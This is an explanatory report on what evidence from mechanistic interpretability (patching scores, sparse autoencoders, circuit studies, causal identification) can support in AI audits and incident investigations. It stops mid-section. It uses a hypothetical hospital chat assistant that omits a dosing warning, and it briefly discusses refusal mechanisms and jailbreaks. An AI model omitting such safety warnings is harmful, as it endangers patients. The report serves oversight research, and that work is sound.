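# Evidence for explaining what happens inside AI systems in audits and incident investigations

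## What auditors and investigators ask of a model's internals

Outsiders examine an AI system before people rely on it, to certify that it behaves acceptably, and after it has done harm, to find out why. In either case, the developer may offer a mechanism claim, which is a claim that a named part of the model, among thousands or millions, performs a named function in producing the behaviour. A regulator or investigator then has to decide whether to rely on that claim.

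The claim is hard to check because nobody designed the mechanism. Developers design a training process, which produces a very large set of numbers that happen to work. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover the mechanisms from those numbers. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets a practical test for success, which is whether researchers can use their understanding of a network's mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling it.

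### Three claims that need different proof

In a hypothetical case, a hospital runs a chat assistant that normally adds a warning when a patient asks about changing a dose. The assistant tells one patient to double a dose without adding the warning. The developer reports that an internal part of the model, which its engineers have labelled "the user is a clinician", explains the omission. This explanation could mean three different things.

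The claim that part of a model is responsible for a behaviour could mean that the part can affect the behaviour. An engineer can prove this by increasing the part's activity and observing that the model's warnings disappear. But engineers can raise that activity far above any level a real conversation produces, and a large enough increase may change behaviour that the part has no role in during ordinary use.

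The claim could mean that the part normally produces the behaviour. In that case, the developer has to show that the part is active at its natural strength when the assistant omits warnings, and that removing it brings the warnings back. Both results have to hold across the range of conversations the claim covers, not just in a few chosen examples.

Or it could mean that the part produced this one output, to this patient, on this evening. Proving that requires the record of the conversation and the exact version of the model that was running. The investigator wants to know whether the same conversation would have ended with a warning if the part had been turned down and everything else had stayed the same. Even a well-supported account of how the model normally drops warnings does not answer this, because the part may be the usual cause but have been inactive that evening. A badly edited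 system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) may have caused the omission instead.

Sharkey and colleagues make a related distinction between two lines of research in the field's history. One studied why a model made a particular decision. The other studied how a model solves a general class of problems, and came to be called mechanistic interpretability. Investigators who use its tools are therefore often applying them to a question the tools were not built to answer.

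### Components, activations, features and circuits

A language model turns a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads move information from one position in the text to another, and blocks of neurons transform the information at each position. At the end, the model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and these scores determine the tokens' probabilities. A component is any identifiable part of the model, whether a neuron, an attention head, a layer, or a direction in its activations. Even GPT-2 small, an old model that is a standard test subject for this research, has 144 attention heads and 12 blocks of neurons. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) counts 32,491 connections in it along which one part can feed another.

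A model's weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations are the numbers its components produce while processing an input, so they change with the input. An investigator who has the weights but not the input cannot recover the activations from the incident.

Many neurons in a network respond to several unrelated things, which undermined researchers' early hope of reading networks neuron by neuron. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons. This works provided that few concepts are active at once. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that they take to represent one concept each. In a network with only two neurons, a feature might be the direction (0.6, 0.8). If the neurons'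 activations on some text are 3 and 4, the feature's strength is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The arithmetic is the same in real models, which use thousands of dimensions.

To find features, researchers often train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate two-layer network that rewrites the model's activations as a small number of active features and then rebuilds the activations from them. The rebuilt activations don't fully match the originals. In an experiment cited by Sharkey and colleagues, researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the output of an SAE with 16 million features, and the model then performed like one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The features an SAE finds also depend on its training text. SAEs trained on general text mostly lacked good features for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat-formatted text had them. If an auditor finds no feature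 for a dangerous behaviour, the SAE may have missed it.

Researchers still disagree about how poorly single neurons serve as units of analysis. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire argues that much of the confusion comes from poor tools. For example, one neuron in an image model fires at a seemingly arbitrary pair, foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, but tests with other pictures show that it fires at pointed objects generally. He estimates that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL have one main meaning; in 2023 he had interpreted 1.7% of that model's neurons. For certification, the 70% figure matters less than an objection from Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. He doubts that such interpretations can guarantee a complete picture, because a neuron with a harmless main meaning may do something else in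 combination with others.

A circuit is a set of connected components said to carry out one task together. In the best-studied example, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this to a group of attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others reduce the attention paid to the repeated name, and "name mover" heads copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers test a proposed circuit partly by its faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit, run alone, reproduces the whole model's behaviour.

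### Three kinds of evidence

Activation analysis records activations without changing them. Researchers use it to find what a component responds to and what information can be read from it, sometimes by training a small classifier, or probe, to recover a concept from the activations. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) recorded the name mover heads on 500 ordinary prompts and found that the heads placed on average 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. That fits the proposed function, but it is only a correlation. A probe can also recover information that the model carries but never uses, so in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) advise auditors to follow probing with interventions, which causal theorists place on a different rung of the "causal ladder" from observations.

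In a causal intervention, an investigator changes an activation while the model runs and measures the change in the output. Ablation removes a component's contribution, for example by setting it to zero or to its average. Steering adds or subtracts a chosen direction. Activation patching replaces an activation with the one recorded on another input, which makes it more selective than ablation. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate the difference with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Ablating a component disturbs all the information it carries, including the language, the landmark and the fact that the sentence is about a place. Patching in activations from "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark, and patching from an Italian version changes only the language. However, a patched or zeroed activation may leave the network in a state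 that no real text would produce, and Lan and colleagues warn that steering can stop working on unfamiliar inputs.

In a hand-built reconstruction, a person writes the weights or rules that an explanation implies, substitutes them for part of the model, and checks whether the result does the same job. Researchers did this with curve detectors in an image model. Vague explanations fail this test because nobody can write weights from them. Two different procedures can give the same outputs, so a successful replacement shows that the written mechanism could do the job, but not that the model uses it.

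None of the three protects an examiner from an explanation that is plausible but wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, SAEs and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights that have learned nothing. One defence is a matched control, which is a comparison intervention built in the same way as the real one but without the information under test. In a steering experiment, for example, the control could be an equally long push in a random direction.

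### What a patching score means

Patching results reach an auditor as numbers, and the commonest number needs some care. The procedure takes three runs. In the clean run the model receives "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the researcher stores its activations. In the corrupted run it receives "The Colosseum is in". In the patched run it receives the Colosseum prompt again, but with one component's activation replaced by the value stored from the clean run. The score in each run is the logit for "Paris" minus the logit for "Rome". The normalised patching effect is then

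effect = (patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted).

Suppose the clean run scores 4.0, the corrupted run 0 and the patched run 3.2. The effect is (3.2 − 0) / (4.0 − 0) = 0.8, so restoring this one activation closed 80% of the gap between the corrupted and clean runs for this pair of prompts and this scoring method.

The effects of different components need not add up to 1, so a score of 0.8 does not mean that a component contributes 80% of the result. Another component could score 0.9 on the same prompts. A component late in the network receives the results of earlier ones, so its stored clean activation also includes their contributions.

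A result of 0.8 also does not mean that the behaviour would collapse without the component. Putting clean activations into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Putting corrupted activations into a clean run (noising) tests whether the clean ones are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If an output requires both component A and component B, breaking either one destroys the output, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either component is enough, restoring one brings the output back, but breaking only one has no effect. Real models contain such backups, which may take over when a researcher disables an attention head. In one study, the backup made up about 0.7 of the lost effect, so a test that only disabled the head would find about 0.3 of its contribution.

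Patching in either direction produces a normalised number, so a report has to state which direction it used. In *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, 1.0 means the patch fully removed the model's preference, whereas under Zhang and Nanda's definition, 1 means full restoration.

The result also depends on the scale. If Paris and Rome were the only possible answers, the invented logit scores would correspond to probabilities for Paris of about 0.98 in the clean run, 0.50 in the corrupted run and 0.96 in the patched run. Applying the same formula to these probabilities gives roughly 0.96 instead of 0.8, although nothing in the model has changed. How the prompt is corrupted can matter more. Zhang and Nanda looked for the layers that recall facts in GPT-2 XL, first by adding random noise to the subject of the sentence and then by swapping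 the subject for a similar one. Noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the peak from swapping, which hardly stood out.

A patch can also appear to succeed by damaging the model. If the corrupted score is −4.0 and the clean score is 4.0, a patch that only destroys the model's ability to tell the two cities apart raises the score to 0. The effect is then 0.5, although the patch has restored no knowledge of Paris. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately for this reason. Effects can also fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) notes this for a version of the formula that divides by the absolute size of the gap. That version handles prompts that the model gets wrong even in the clean run, where the plain ratio would give a higher effect to a patch that made the answer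 worse.

All of this holds only for the prompts tested. An effect of 0.8 is good evidence that a component can affect a behaviour, and many such results on varied prompts, in both directions, begin to support a claim about what normally produces that behaviour. The figure is weak evidence about a single harmful output unless the clean or the corrupted prompt is the text from the incident.

### Audit and incident investigation

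An audit judges a system against a criterion. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) defines it as a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. The paper separates verification, which checks whether a specific claim is true, from evaluation, which measures or characterises a system. An auditor can verify a claim about a model's mechanism, or use it to support a broader claim, such as that a safeguard will hold on untested inputs. To support a broader claim, the mechanism claim has to concern what the model normally does.

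Most outside evaluators currently have black-box access, which lets them send the model inputs and read its outputs. Verifying a claim about the model's internal mechanisms requires white-box access, which lets them inspect and alter its weights and activations. Brundage and colleagues want auditors' access to internals to be proportional to the audit's scope and the confidence it is meant to give.

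Mahale's standard for an audit is that two auditors reach the same conclusion, which access to a model's internals does not guarantee. He applied 15,840 combinations of published analysis settings to GPT-2 small and the task with the two names, and 7,561 of them yielded a claim about where the behaviour arises and how widely it is spread. The most common claim (41.1%) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. These percentages may not carry over to larger systems or other tasks, but they show that competent analysts using the same tool could file contradictory documents. That is a serious problem where the law requires technical documentation.

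An incident investigation explains an event. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adopts the OECD's definition of an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm to health, critical infrastructure, rights, property, communities or the environment. The paper treats such an event as the end of a chain of causes, which includes system factors such as training data and system prompts, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and errors in how the system handled its inputs and chose its actions. A claim about a mechanism inside the model covers at most a few of these causes. In the hospital case, it might explain why the model treated a patient as a clinician, but not who approved the assistant for patients' use.

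Investigators may need to rerun an incident to see which features explain the behaviour. Ezell and colleagues therefore ask developers to keep complete inputs, version records and settings, and to grant white-box access in severe cases. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) plans such inquiries from an insurer's perspective. It begins with logs and root causes, and adds that investigators "could potentially" use interpretability. It gives equal weight to the institutional choices behind a deployment, following the model of aviation inquiries.

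There are three views on what evidence is enough to support a finding in an audit or investigation. Some think an examiner may rely on a claim about a model's internal mechanism when activation analysis, causal interventions and a hand-built reconstruction all support it, because each method can catch errors the others miss. Others think agreement among methods is not enough, and that developers must also state their identification assumptions (the conditions under which a result singles out one causal explanation) and test them against matched controls. The third view is that findings should rest on the system's behaviour and the records of what happened, with internal evidence used mainly to suggest where to look.

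## The case for combining several kinds of evidence

Every method for studying a network's internals can mislead, but not all in the same way. Some researchers would therefore accept a claim about a mechanism once several methods support it. A wrong explanation may pass one test because of a flaw in that test, but it is much less likely to pass several tests whose flaws are unrelated.

Scientists relied on this argument long before anyone applied it to neural networks. In *Representing and Intervening* (1983), the philosopher Ian Hacking asked why biologists should believe that the small dense bodies they saw in blood platelets through an electron microscope were real, since the instrument might have created them. He answered that a fluorescence microscope, which works on different physical principles, showed the same bodies in the same places. It would be an extraordinary coincidence if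 two unrelated processes produced the same false picture.

The argument depends on the errors being independent. Suppose each of three tests passes one wrong explanation in five. If their errors are independent, all three will pass the same wrong explanation only one time in 125 (1/5 × 1/5 × 1/5). But suppose one wrong explanation in ten passes all three tests for a shared reason, perhaps because they all use the same unrepresentative images. Each test may still pass one wrong explanation in five overall, but about one in ten will now pass all three. Adding tests therefore helps much less than choosing tests that can go wrong in different ways.

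### What ten neurons respond to

The standard example is *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), which gives seven arguments that ten neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. InceptionV1 is a network that sorts photographs into categories such as dog breeds and vehicles. The neurons are in an early layer and respond most to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own preferred orientation. The network developed these curve detectors even though it was trained only to name what was in a photograph.

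*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) divides the claim that certain neurons detect curves into four parts, and no single experiment could establish all of them. Curves themselves must cause each neuron's response, rather than something that often appears alongside curves. Each neuron must respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures. It must also have no important second function. Finally, the ten neurons studied must together cover all orientations.

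The researchers used feature visualisation to show that curves cause the response. This procedure starts with random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the neuron's activation. It produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded it for producing varied images. Everything in the finished image is there because it raised the activation, so this is stronger evidence than a correlation. However, the procedure only finds what activates the neuron most. A neuron could respond strongly to curves but also respond weakly, and far more often, to something else. Chris Olah, who led this research at OpenAI, said in his talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) that such images suggest names for neurons but are not decisive evidence.

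Ordinary photographs show what a neuron does in practice. The researchers focused on one of the ten neurons, 3b:379. It fired on only 11% of the image patches, and usually weakly. The patches that excited it most contained curves at its preferred orientation, while those that excited it moderately had curves that were too flat or slightly tilted. Curves more than 45 degrees away from that orientation suppressed it most.

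Photographs can mislead too. Many of those that most strongly activated neuron 3b:379 showed clocks, so someone looking only at the photographs might have concluded that it detected clocks. The researchers checked by tracing each response back one layer. Before negative values are set to zero, the neuron's activation is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations plus a constant, so multiplying each of those activations by its weight gives its contribution. The contributions came from curves in the images.

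Next, Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing how strongly each had excited the neuron. He labeled each one a curve, an imperfect curve, an unrelated image or an opposing curve. The labels corresponded well to different levels of activation. But strong activations are so rare that, across the full dataset, the neuron would fire weakly or not at all for most images classed as curves.

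Whether this matters depends on how much weight weak activations get. The researchers multiplied each activation level by how often it occurred. An activation of 500 that occurs once in 1,000 images therefore counts as much as an activation of 5 that occurs once in ten, since both add 0.5 to the average. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the total.

The other 45% is the weakest point in the case. *Curve Detectors* attributes it to labelling mistakes and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. When the researchers traced the responses back, they found faint curves in many of the supposedly unrelated images. Cammarata had struggled to see them, partly because staring at hundreds of curves had given him afterimages. He and his colleagues suggest that the neuron detects curves better than a human in these cases. They may be right, but they relied on their own tool to decide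 that the neuron's response was correct and the human label was wrong. Having other people label the images would have been a more independent check.

### Curves drawn to order

Photographs also don't come in series that vary one property at a time, so the researchers tested orientation by rotating photographs that excited one of the neurons. As that neuron's activation faded, the next neuron in the family began to fire, and together the ten neurons covered the full circle, with some gaps. This supports the claim that they detect rotated versions of the same thing.

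The researchers then drew curves, varying the orientation and the curvature. Some of these drawings raised the activation to 24 standard deviations above its average on the dataset. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference. They also used drawings to test a rival explanation, that the neurons respond to any shape with the right orientation. They drew sharp angles and gradually rounded the corners. The neurons responded somewhat to the angles, especially where an angle most resembled a curve, and responded more as the corners became rounder.

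In the same experiments, barely visible changes to a drawn curve could move the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that photographs had not revealed. So even an auditor who accepts that the neurons detect curves has no assurance that they will detect a particular curve.

In another case, photographs corrected an interpretation based on drawings. A neuron in the next layer, 4a:406, responded to drawn curves facing upwards but also, confusingly, to curves at two other angles. Photographs showed that it was responding to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers reclassified it as a detector of tilted circles. This case and the clocks are the study's best evidence for combining methods, because each method caught an error that the other would have missed.

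The same methods can also provide evidence against a simple explanation. *Zoom In* describes another InceptionV1 neuron that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Feature visualisation produced images of whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, which have no shared property. The researchers concluded that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. If their methods had found a single meaning for every neuron they examined, agreement among the methods would be weak evidence.

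### Reading the weights and writing new ones

All the evidence so far is about what activates the neurons, while the remaining arguments cover how the network builds them and what it uses them for.

The curve detectors receive most of their input from line detectors and simpler curve detectors in earlier layers. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each earlier neuron to each later one, with one weight for each relative position in the image. When the two neurons respond most to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid form a curve, so the later neuron in effect detects a small piece of curve at each point along a larger one. Negative weights from earlier detectors with the opposite orientation suppress it. The pattern rotates from one member of the family to the next. Olah and colleagues saw no sign in the weights that anything other than curves makes these neurons fire, although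 they did not understand many of the small weights.

The neurons in the next layer that take input from the curve detectors respond to circles, spirals and curved three-dimensional surfaces, as one would expect if the curve detectors carried information about curves.

A researcher who expects a curve may see one in a grid of 25 numbers even if it isn't there. Building a reconstruction by hand makes this mistake less likely, because the researcher has to specify which neurons to connect, at which positions and with which sign.

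Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of an empty network according to the explanation. In his slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), he calls the result a "clean room reimplementation" of hundreds of neurons over five layers, using a software engineering term for rebuilding a program without copying its code. Rohin Shah of DeepMind, who summarised the work in the Alignment Newsletter, wrote that Olah set about 50,000 weights without looking at the original network.

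The reconstruction begins with filters that respond to edges at particular orientations. It combines these into detectors for rough lines, then for proper lines and small curves, and finally for full curves. Each step follows the same rule of placing positive weights along the tangent of the shape being built. The program also makes rotated copies of each neuron, so one rule produces a family of neurons. Shah estimates that this symmetry cuts how much a person has to understand by a factor of about 50, which helps explain how anyone could write 50,000 weights from a short description.

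Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) showed both networks the same drawn curves and measured the activations. In *Curve Circuits*, they report that the hand-written neurons approximate the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. According to Shah, the hand-written neurons were less robust to colours and textures. The explanation therefore covered how the original network detects shape but missed part of what makes it work on real photographs.

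This result is stronger evidence for the explanation when combined with the weights than it would be alone. A successful copy might use a different procedure from the original, and a pattern in the original weights might be too weak to detect curves. Here the researchers found the pattern in the original and then showed that the same pattern, written from scratch, is enough to detect curves. A rival explanation would have to account for both findings. In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, Olah called being able to write the weights by hand "a very high standard for understanding systems".

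The hand-written neurons and InceptionV1's own have similar activations on drawn curves, but the rest of the network may not classify photographs as well with the hand-written neurons as with its own. To find out, an auditor has to substitute them and measure the classifications.

*Curve Detectors* concludes that if every perspective gives the same account, "it's unlikely we're missing something big". *Zoom In* is more careful, allowing that the neurons may have a secondary trigger but arguing that any such trigger must be rare or weak. It adds that the evidence appears to meet the standards of neuroscience, from which the researchers borrowed several methods.

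The ten neurons studied in *Curve Detectors* left gaps in the range of curve orientations, which the paper partly explained by other neurons that respond to curves at two orientations. Gorton (2024) later applied sparse autoencoders to the same network and found additional curve detectors that fill gaps in the family. These lay in combinations of neurons, so a study of single neurons would miss them. The original finding survived, but the methods behind it all relied on the assumption that the neuron was the right unit to study, so their agreement could not reveal what that assumption left out.

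### A circuit in GPT-2

Language models are harder to study this way because there is no equivalent of drawing a curve at every angle, and words interact over long distances. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues chose the task of completing the sentence about John and Mary, which they called indirect object identification. This task avoids some of these difficulties, and they could generate as many such sentences as they liked.

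The researchers measured performance as the logit for the correct name minus the logit for the repeated one. Over 100,000 sentences the average difference was 3.56, and the model gave the correct name the higher logit 99.3% of the time. To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output, using patching to identify the attention heads that directly affected the score, then the earlier heads that affected those, and so on. The circuit they found contains 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven groups.

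Several kinds of evidence support the claim that the name mover heads copy names. Patching showed that these heads affect the score, and recordings showed that they attend to the correct name. The researchers also used the heads' weights to calculate what each head would output if it attended only to one name. That name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

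When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads took over the copying. From ablation alone, an investigator might have concluded that the name movers had little to do with the behaviour. But the researchers also had evidence of the name movers' function from patching and the weights, so they took the small drop as a clue that the model had backups, and added the backup heads to the circuit.

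Wang and colleagues then set three tests for the circuit as a whole. F(M) is the average logit difference for the whole model, and F(C) is the average for the circuit alone. They ran the circuit alone by replacing the activations of every head outside it with their averages over similar sentences containing three different names. Those sentences have no repeated name, so the averages carry no information about which name is the right answer.

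Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

|F(M) − F(C)| should be small.

The gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit reproduced 87% of the model's performance on this measure. (Later researchers found that such scores can depend heavily on how one ablates the rest of the model.)

A faithful circuit may still leave out important parts, such as backups. If A can do the whole task and B is its backup, a circuit containing only A is perfectly faithful, but disabling A breaks the circuit while the model carries on with B. Completeness tests for this by removing the same set of components, K, from the circuit and from the model:

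|F(C without K) − F(M without K)| should be small for every K in the circuit.

With 26 heads there are about 67 million possible sets, so the researchers could only sample them. When they removed random sets, or whole groups of heads with the same function, the circuit's score stayed close to the model's. But when they searched for bad cases, they found sets that produced gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's entire score. They therefore reported that the circuit was incomplete. The test was still useful for comparing circuits, because a smaller circuit they had drawn up without the backup heads did about as well on faithfulness but worse on completeness.

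Minimality checks for the opposite fault, which is including heads that do nothing. Without it, a researcher could get a perfect faithfulness score by calling the whole model the circuit. For each head v, there should be some set K whose removal makes v matter:

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)| should be large for at least one K.

The set K is needed because of the backup heads. Removing one backup head may change nothing while the others still work, but removing it after the others have been removed reveals its contribution. The researchers found a suitable K for every head in the circuit, although some backup heads had only a small effect.

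This study had no hand-built reconstruction. The isolated circuit kept its trained weights, so its success showed that the researchers had found most of the right heads, but not that they had correctly described what each head does. They had to rely on the evidence about individual heads and groups of heads to support those descriptions.

### An algorithm for adding on a clock

Neel Nanda and colleagues came closer to testing a complete description in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) with a single layer to add numbers modulo 113, which means the numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 30 gives 17. The network saw 30% of all possible pairs during training and eventually learned to answer the rest.

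The researchers found that it had learned to add by rotation. It represents each number a as an angle, using the sine and cosine of wa, where w sets how far each step turns. It combines these values with standard trigonometric identities to get the sine and cosine of w(a + b). It then scores each possible answer c in proportion to

cos(w(a + b − c)).

The score is highest when c is the right answer, because the angle is then zero or a whole number of turns, and its cosine is 1. A single slow rotation would barely distinguish the right answer from its neighbours. If each step turned the angle by 1/113 of a circle, an answer that was off by one would score 0.998. The network uses five faster rotations, with steps 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and an answer off by one would score about −2.

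The first evidence was that the network's activations and weights both showed regular waves at these five frequencies. Of the 512 neurons in the network's middle layer, 433 closely followed simple formulas made of sines and cosines. The researchers then checked the explanation by intervening, replacing those neurons' activations with the values from the formulas. The network's loss, a measure of its error, rose by only 3%, and it got just as many answers right.

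They also removed individual frequencies from the network's output scores. Removing any of the five frequencies in the explanation greatly increased the loss, while removing others did no harm. When they removed everything except those five, the loss fell by 70%, which suggests that the rest was noise. These results would be unlikely if the explanation of the algorithm were badly wrong.

Replacing neurons with formulas is a partial hand-built reconstruction. The researchers chose the form of each formula but fitted its coefficients to the neuron's recorded activations, which makes this less strict than the hand-built reconstruction for curves. However, they also put the formulas into the working network and measured its final answers, which is a stricter test than the curve reconstruction had.

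### Acting on the part and on the whole

The philosopher Carl Craver argues in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that it takes two kinds of experiment to show that something is a working part of a mechanism. One should show that changing the part changes what the whole does, and the other that making the whole do its task changes what the part does. Neuroscientists do the first kind when they stimulate or disable a brain region and watch behaviour, and the second when they give a person a task and record from the region.

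Disabling a component and observing its activity each guard against mistakes that could come from using the other method alone. Disabling a power supply stops a computer from doing arithmetic, but the power supply does not do the arithmetic, and it behaves in much the same way whichever numbers the computer is adding. An indicator light may flicker with every calculation, but unplugging it does not affect the answers. A component is much more likely to belong to the mechanism if its activity varies with the calculation and disabling it changes the answers.

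The two transformer studies meet both conditions. Changing the names in a sentence changes where the name mover heads attend, and patching those heads changes which name the model favours. In the addition network, the activations vary with the numbers being added, and removing a key frequency makes the network's answers less accurate.

The evidence for the curve detectors is more one-sided. Showing the network thousands of images and watching the neurons is thorough evidence from the whole to the part. But none of the seven arguments in *Zoom In* comes from disabling the curve detectors and measuring the effect on the network's classifications. The researchers did try this kind of test on a different circuit, and Olah reports that when they removed a detector for right-facing animal heads and necks, the network misclassified animals facing right. The seven arguments strongly support the claim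 that the curve detectors detect curves, but an investigator would also need to know how much a particular classification depends on them, and the arguments provide much less evidence of that.

### How far the examples reach

Each of these studies succeeded partly because the researchers chose what to study. *Curve Detectors* acknowledges this. Curves are easy to draw, and the neurons are only a few layers from the input, so the researchers could follow every connection back to the image. The GPT-2 study used sentences built from templates, each with one correct name and one obvious wrong one. Modular addition has a short mathematical description, and the network was trained only to perform it.

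Even under these conditions the work was slow. The researchers expected to understand the curve detectors in a week but spent months on them. In 2020 Olah estimated that his team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, and he said that nobody completely understood any non-trivial network. A year later he estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had 50,000 parameters, when the largest language models already had hundreds of billions. He hoped that repeated patterns, like the rotated copies among the curve detectors, would make larger networks easier to understand, but Shah wondered whether language has anything comparable to rotation.

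Superposition makes the problem worse. Olah said in 2023 that transformers have much more of it than image models, and that unless researchers understand it, they can never rule out a network behaving in ways they did not foresee. Nobody has written out a large language model's features by hand, and researchers who want a readable substitute for part of such a model usually train one.

These researchers could also draw examples at every angle and work out the right answers with trigonometry. An auditor may have to check a claim about when a model refuses a request or whether it misleads its users, and neither method works for those behaviours.

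## The case for stated assumptions and matched controls

A developer may claim to have found the part of a model that makes it refuse harmful requests, because the model refused more often when engineers increased that part's activity. Researchers with a stricter standard of evidence would accept the result but not yet the claim. Changing a network's activity while it runs can change its output for many reasons, most of them unrelated to refusal. These researchers want the developer to state its identification assumptions and show that a matched control does not produce the same effect. Until then, they argue, further methods add little, because each may give an encouraging result for its own irrelevant reason.

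### Refusal on the causal ladder

In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) use refusal as an example to show how much each kind of evidence supports. They rely on the causal ladder, in which the computer scientist Judea Pearl ranks questions on three rungs, from association to intervention to counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

An association is a pattern that researchers observe without changing anything. They might record the activations h in one layer on many prompts, note whether the model refused each prompt, and find that h predicts refusal:

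P(refusal | h) ≠ P(refusal).

This justifies saying that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. An earlier layer may represent something else, such as a violent topic, that influences both these activations and the refusal.

To reach the intervention rung, researchers set the activations to a value h′ of their own choosing, let the rest of the network run as usual, and compare the refusal rate with the ordinary one:

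P(refusal | do(h := h′)) against P(refusal).

The "do" marks a value that researchers set rather than observed. If the two rates differ, intervening on this layer changes refusal under the tested conditions. The researchers still can't call the layer "the refusal mechanism", since other parts of the network may affect the output just as much. They also can't assume that the result holds for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards).

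A counterfactual concerns a case that has already happened. For example, after a jailbreak works, an investigator might ask what change in the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt. The answer applies only to that run. It also depends on specifying what stays fixed when the activations change, which ordinary patching does not do.

Steering belongs on the intervention rung. It gives engineers a handle on refusal, but the direction they add may mix refusal with other concepts.

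Joshi and colleagues also compared 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the experiments behind them. Of the claims they could score, 53.5% allowed a stronger causal reading than the method justified. Typically, researchers ran a patching experiment and then wrote about "the circuit", which suggests there is only one, or trained a probe and wrote that the model "encodes" a concept. Such wording was most common in papers on finding circuits and least common in papers on practical applications.

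The study used language models to rate the claims, with some human checking, and the models agreed with one another only moderately. They also took the wording at face value, although "the circuit" may just mean the one the researchers found. The figure falls to 47% when cases that rest only on such conventions are excluded. Joshi and colleagues treat the figure as a measure of how easily a reader could be misled, not as evidence that the findings are wrong. The readers they have in mind include a regulator who reads only the summary of a technical report.

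### What the evidence leaves open

On this view, a claim should begin with its estimand, the quantity that would answer the question if researchers could compute it exactly. In the hypothetical hospital case, the estimand might be how much the rate of missing warnings falls across all the assistant's conversations when engineers remove the "user is a clinician" feature. A probe's 95% accuracy at detecting that feature is a different quantity, and raising it would not answer the question.

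The evidence may also not be enough to determine the estimand. Joshi and colleagues define an equivalence class as the set of hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the available ways of interacting with the model. Their example is a pair of iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look, weigh and feel the same, so someone can use all three methods, get results that agree, and still not know which filing is magnetised. Bringing a magnet close immediately shows which one it is.

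An estimand is identifiable when every hypothesis left in the class gives it the same value. Researchers therefore need to eliminate only the rival hypotheses that would change that value.

Sparse autoencoders show how a good score can leave the class wide open. The encoder r turns activations x into features, and the decoder q rebuilds the activations from them. Now take any reversible way of mixing the features, a, and add its inverse to the encoder and a itself to the decoder. The rebuilt activations stay exactly the same:

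q(a(a⁻¹(r(x)))) = q(r(x)).

Two versions of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can have identical reconstruction error even if one has separate features for speech and music and the other blends speech and music in both features. Training also rewards the SAE for using few features at a time, which excludes many mixtures, but several sparse solutions can still score about equally well. More varied data can help, because the SAE has no basis for separating sentiment from topic unless the training text includes cases where one changes without the other.

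Circuits have the same problem. Mahale's conflicting claims about GPT-2 small showed it, and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports it for a second task in the same model. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't always leave only one. Méloux and colleagues give an example with two equally minimal explanations, where a symmetry of the model turns each into the other.

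### Assumptions behind each method

Researchers can narrow the class by making assumptions, as long as they state them. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position* (a different paper from Joshi's, despite the title), list the identification assumptions behind four common methods. Three of the methods have already come up, and the fourth is causal abstraction. Researchers using it write a small causal model of a task and match its variables to activations in the network. They then swap those activations between inputs and check whether the output changes as the small model predicts.

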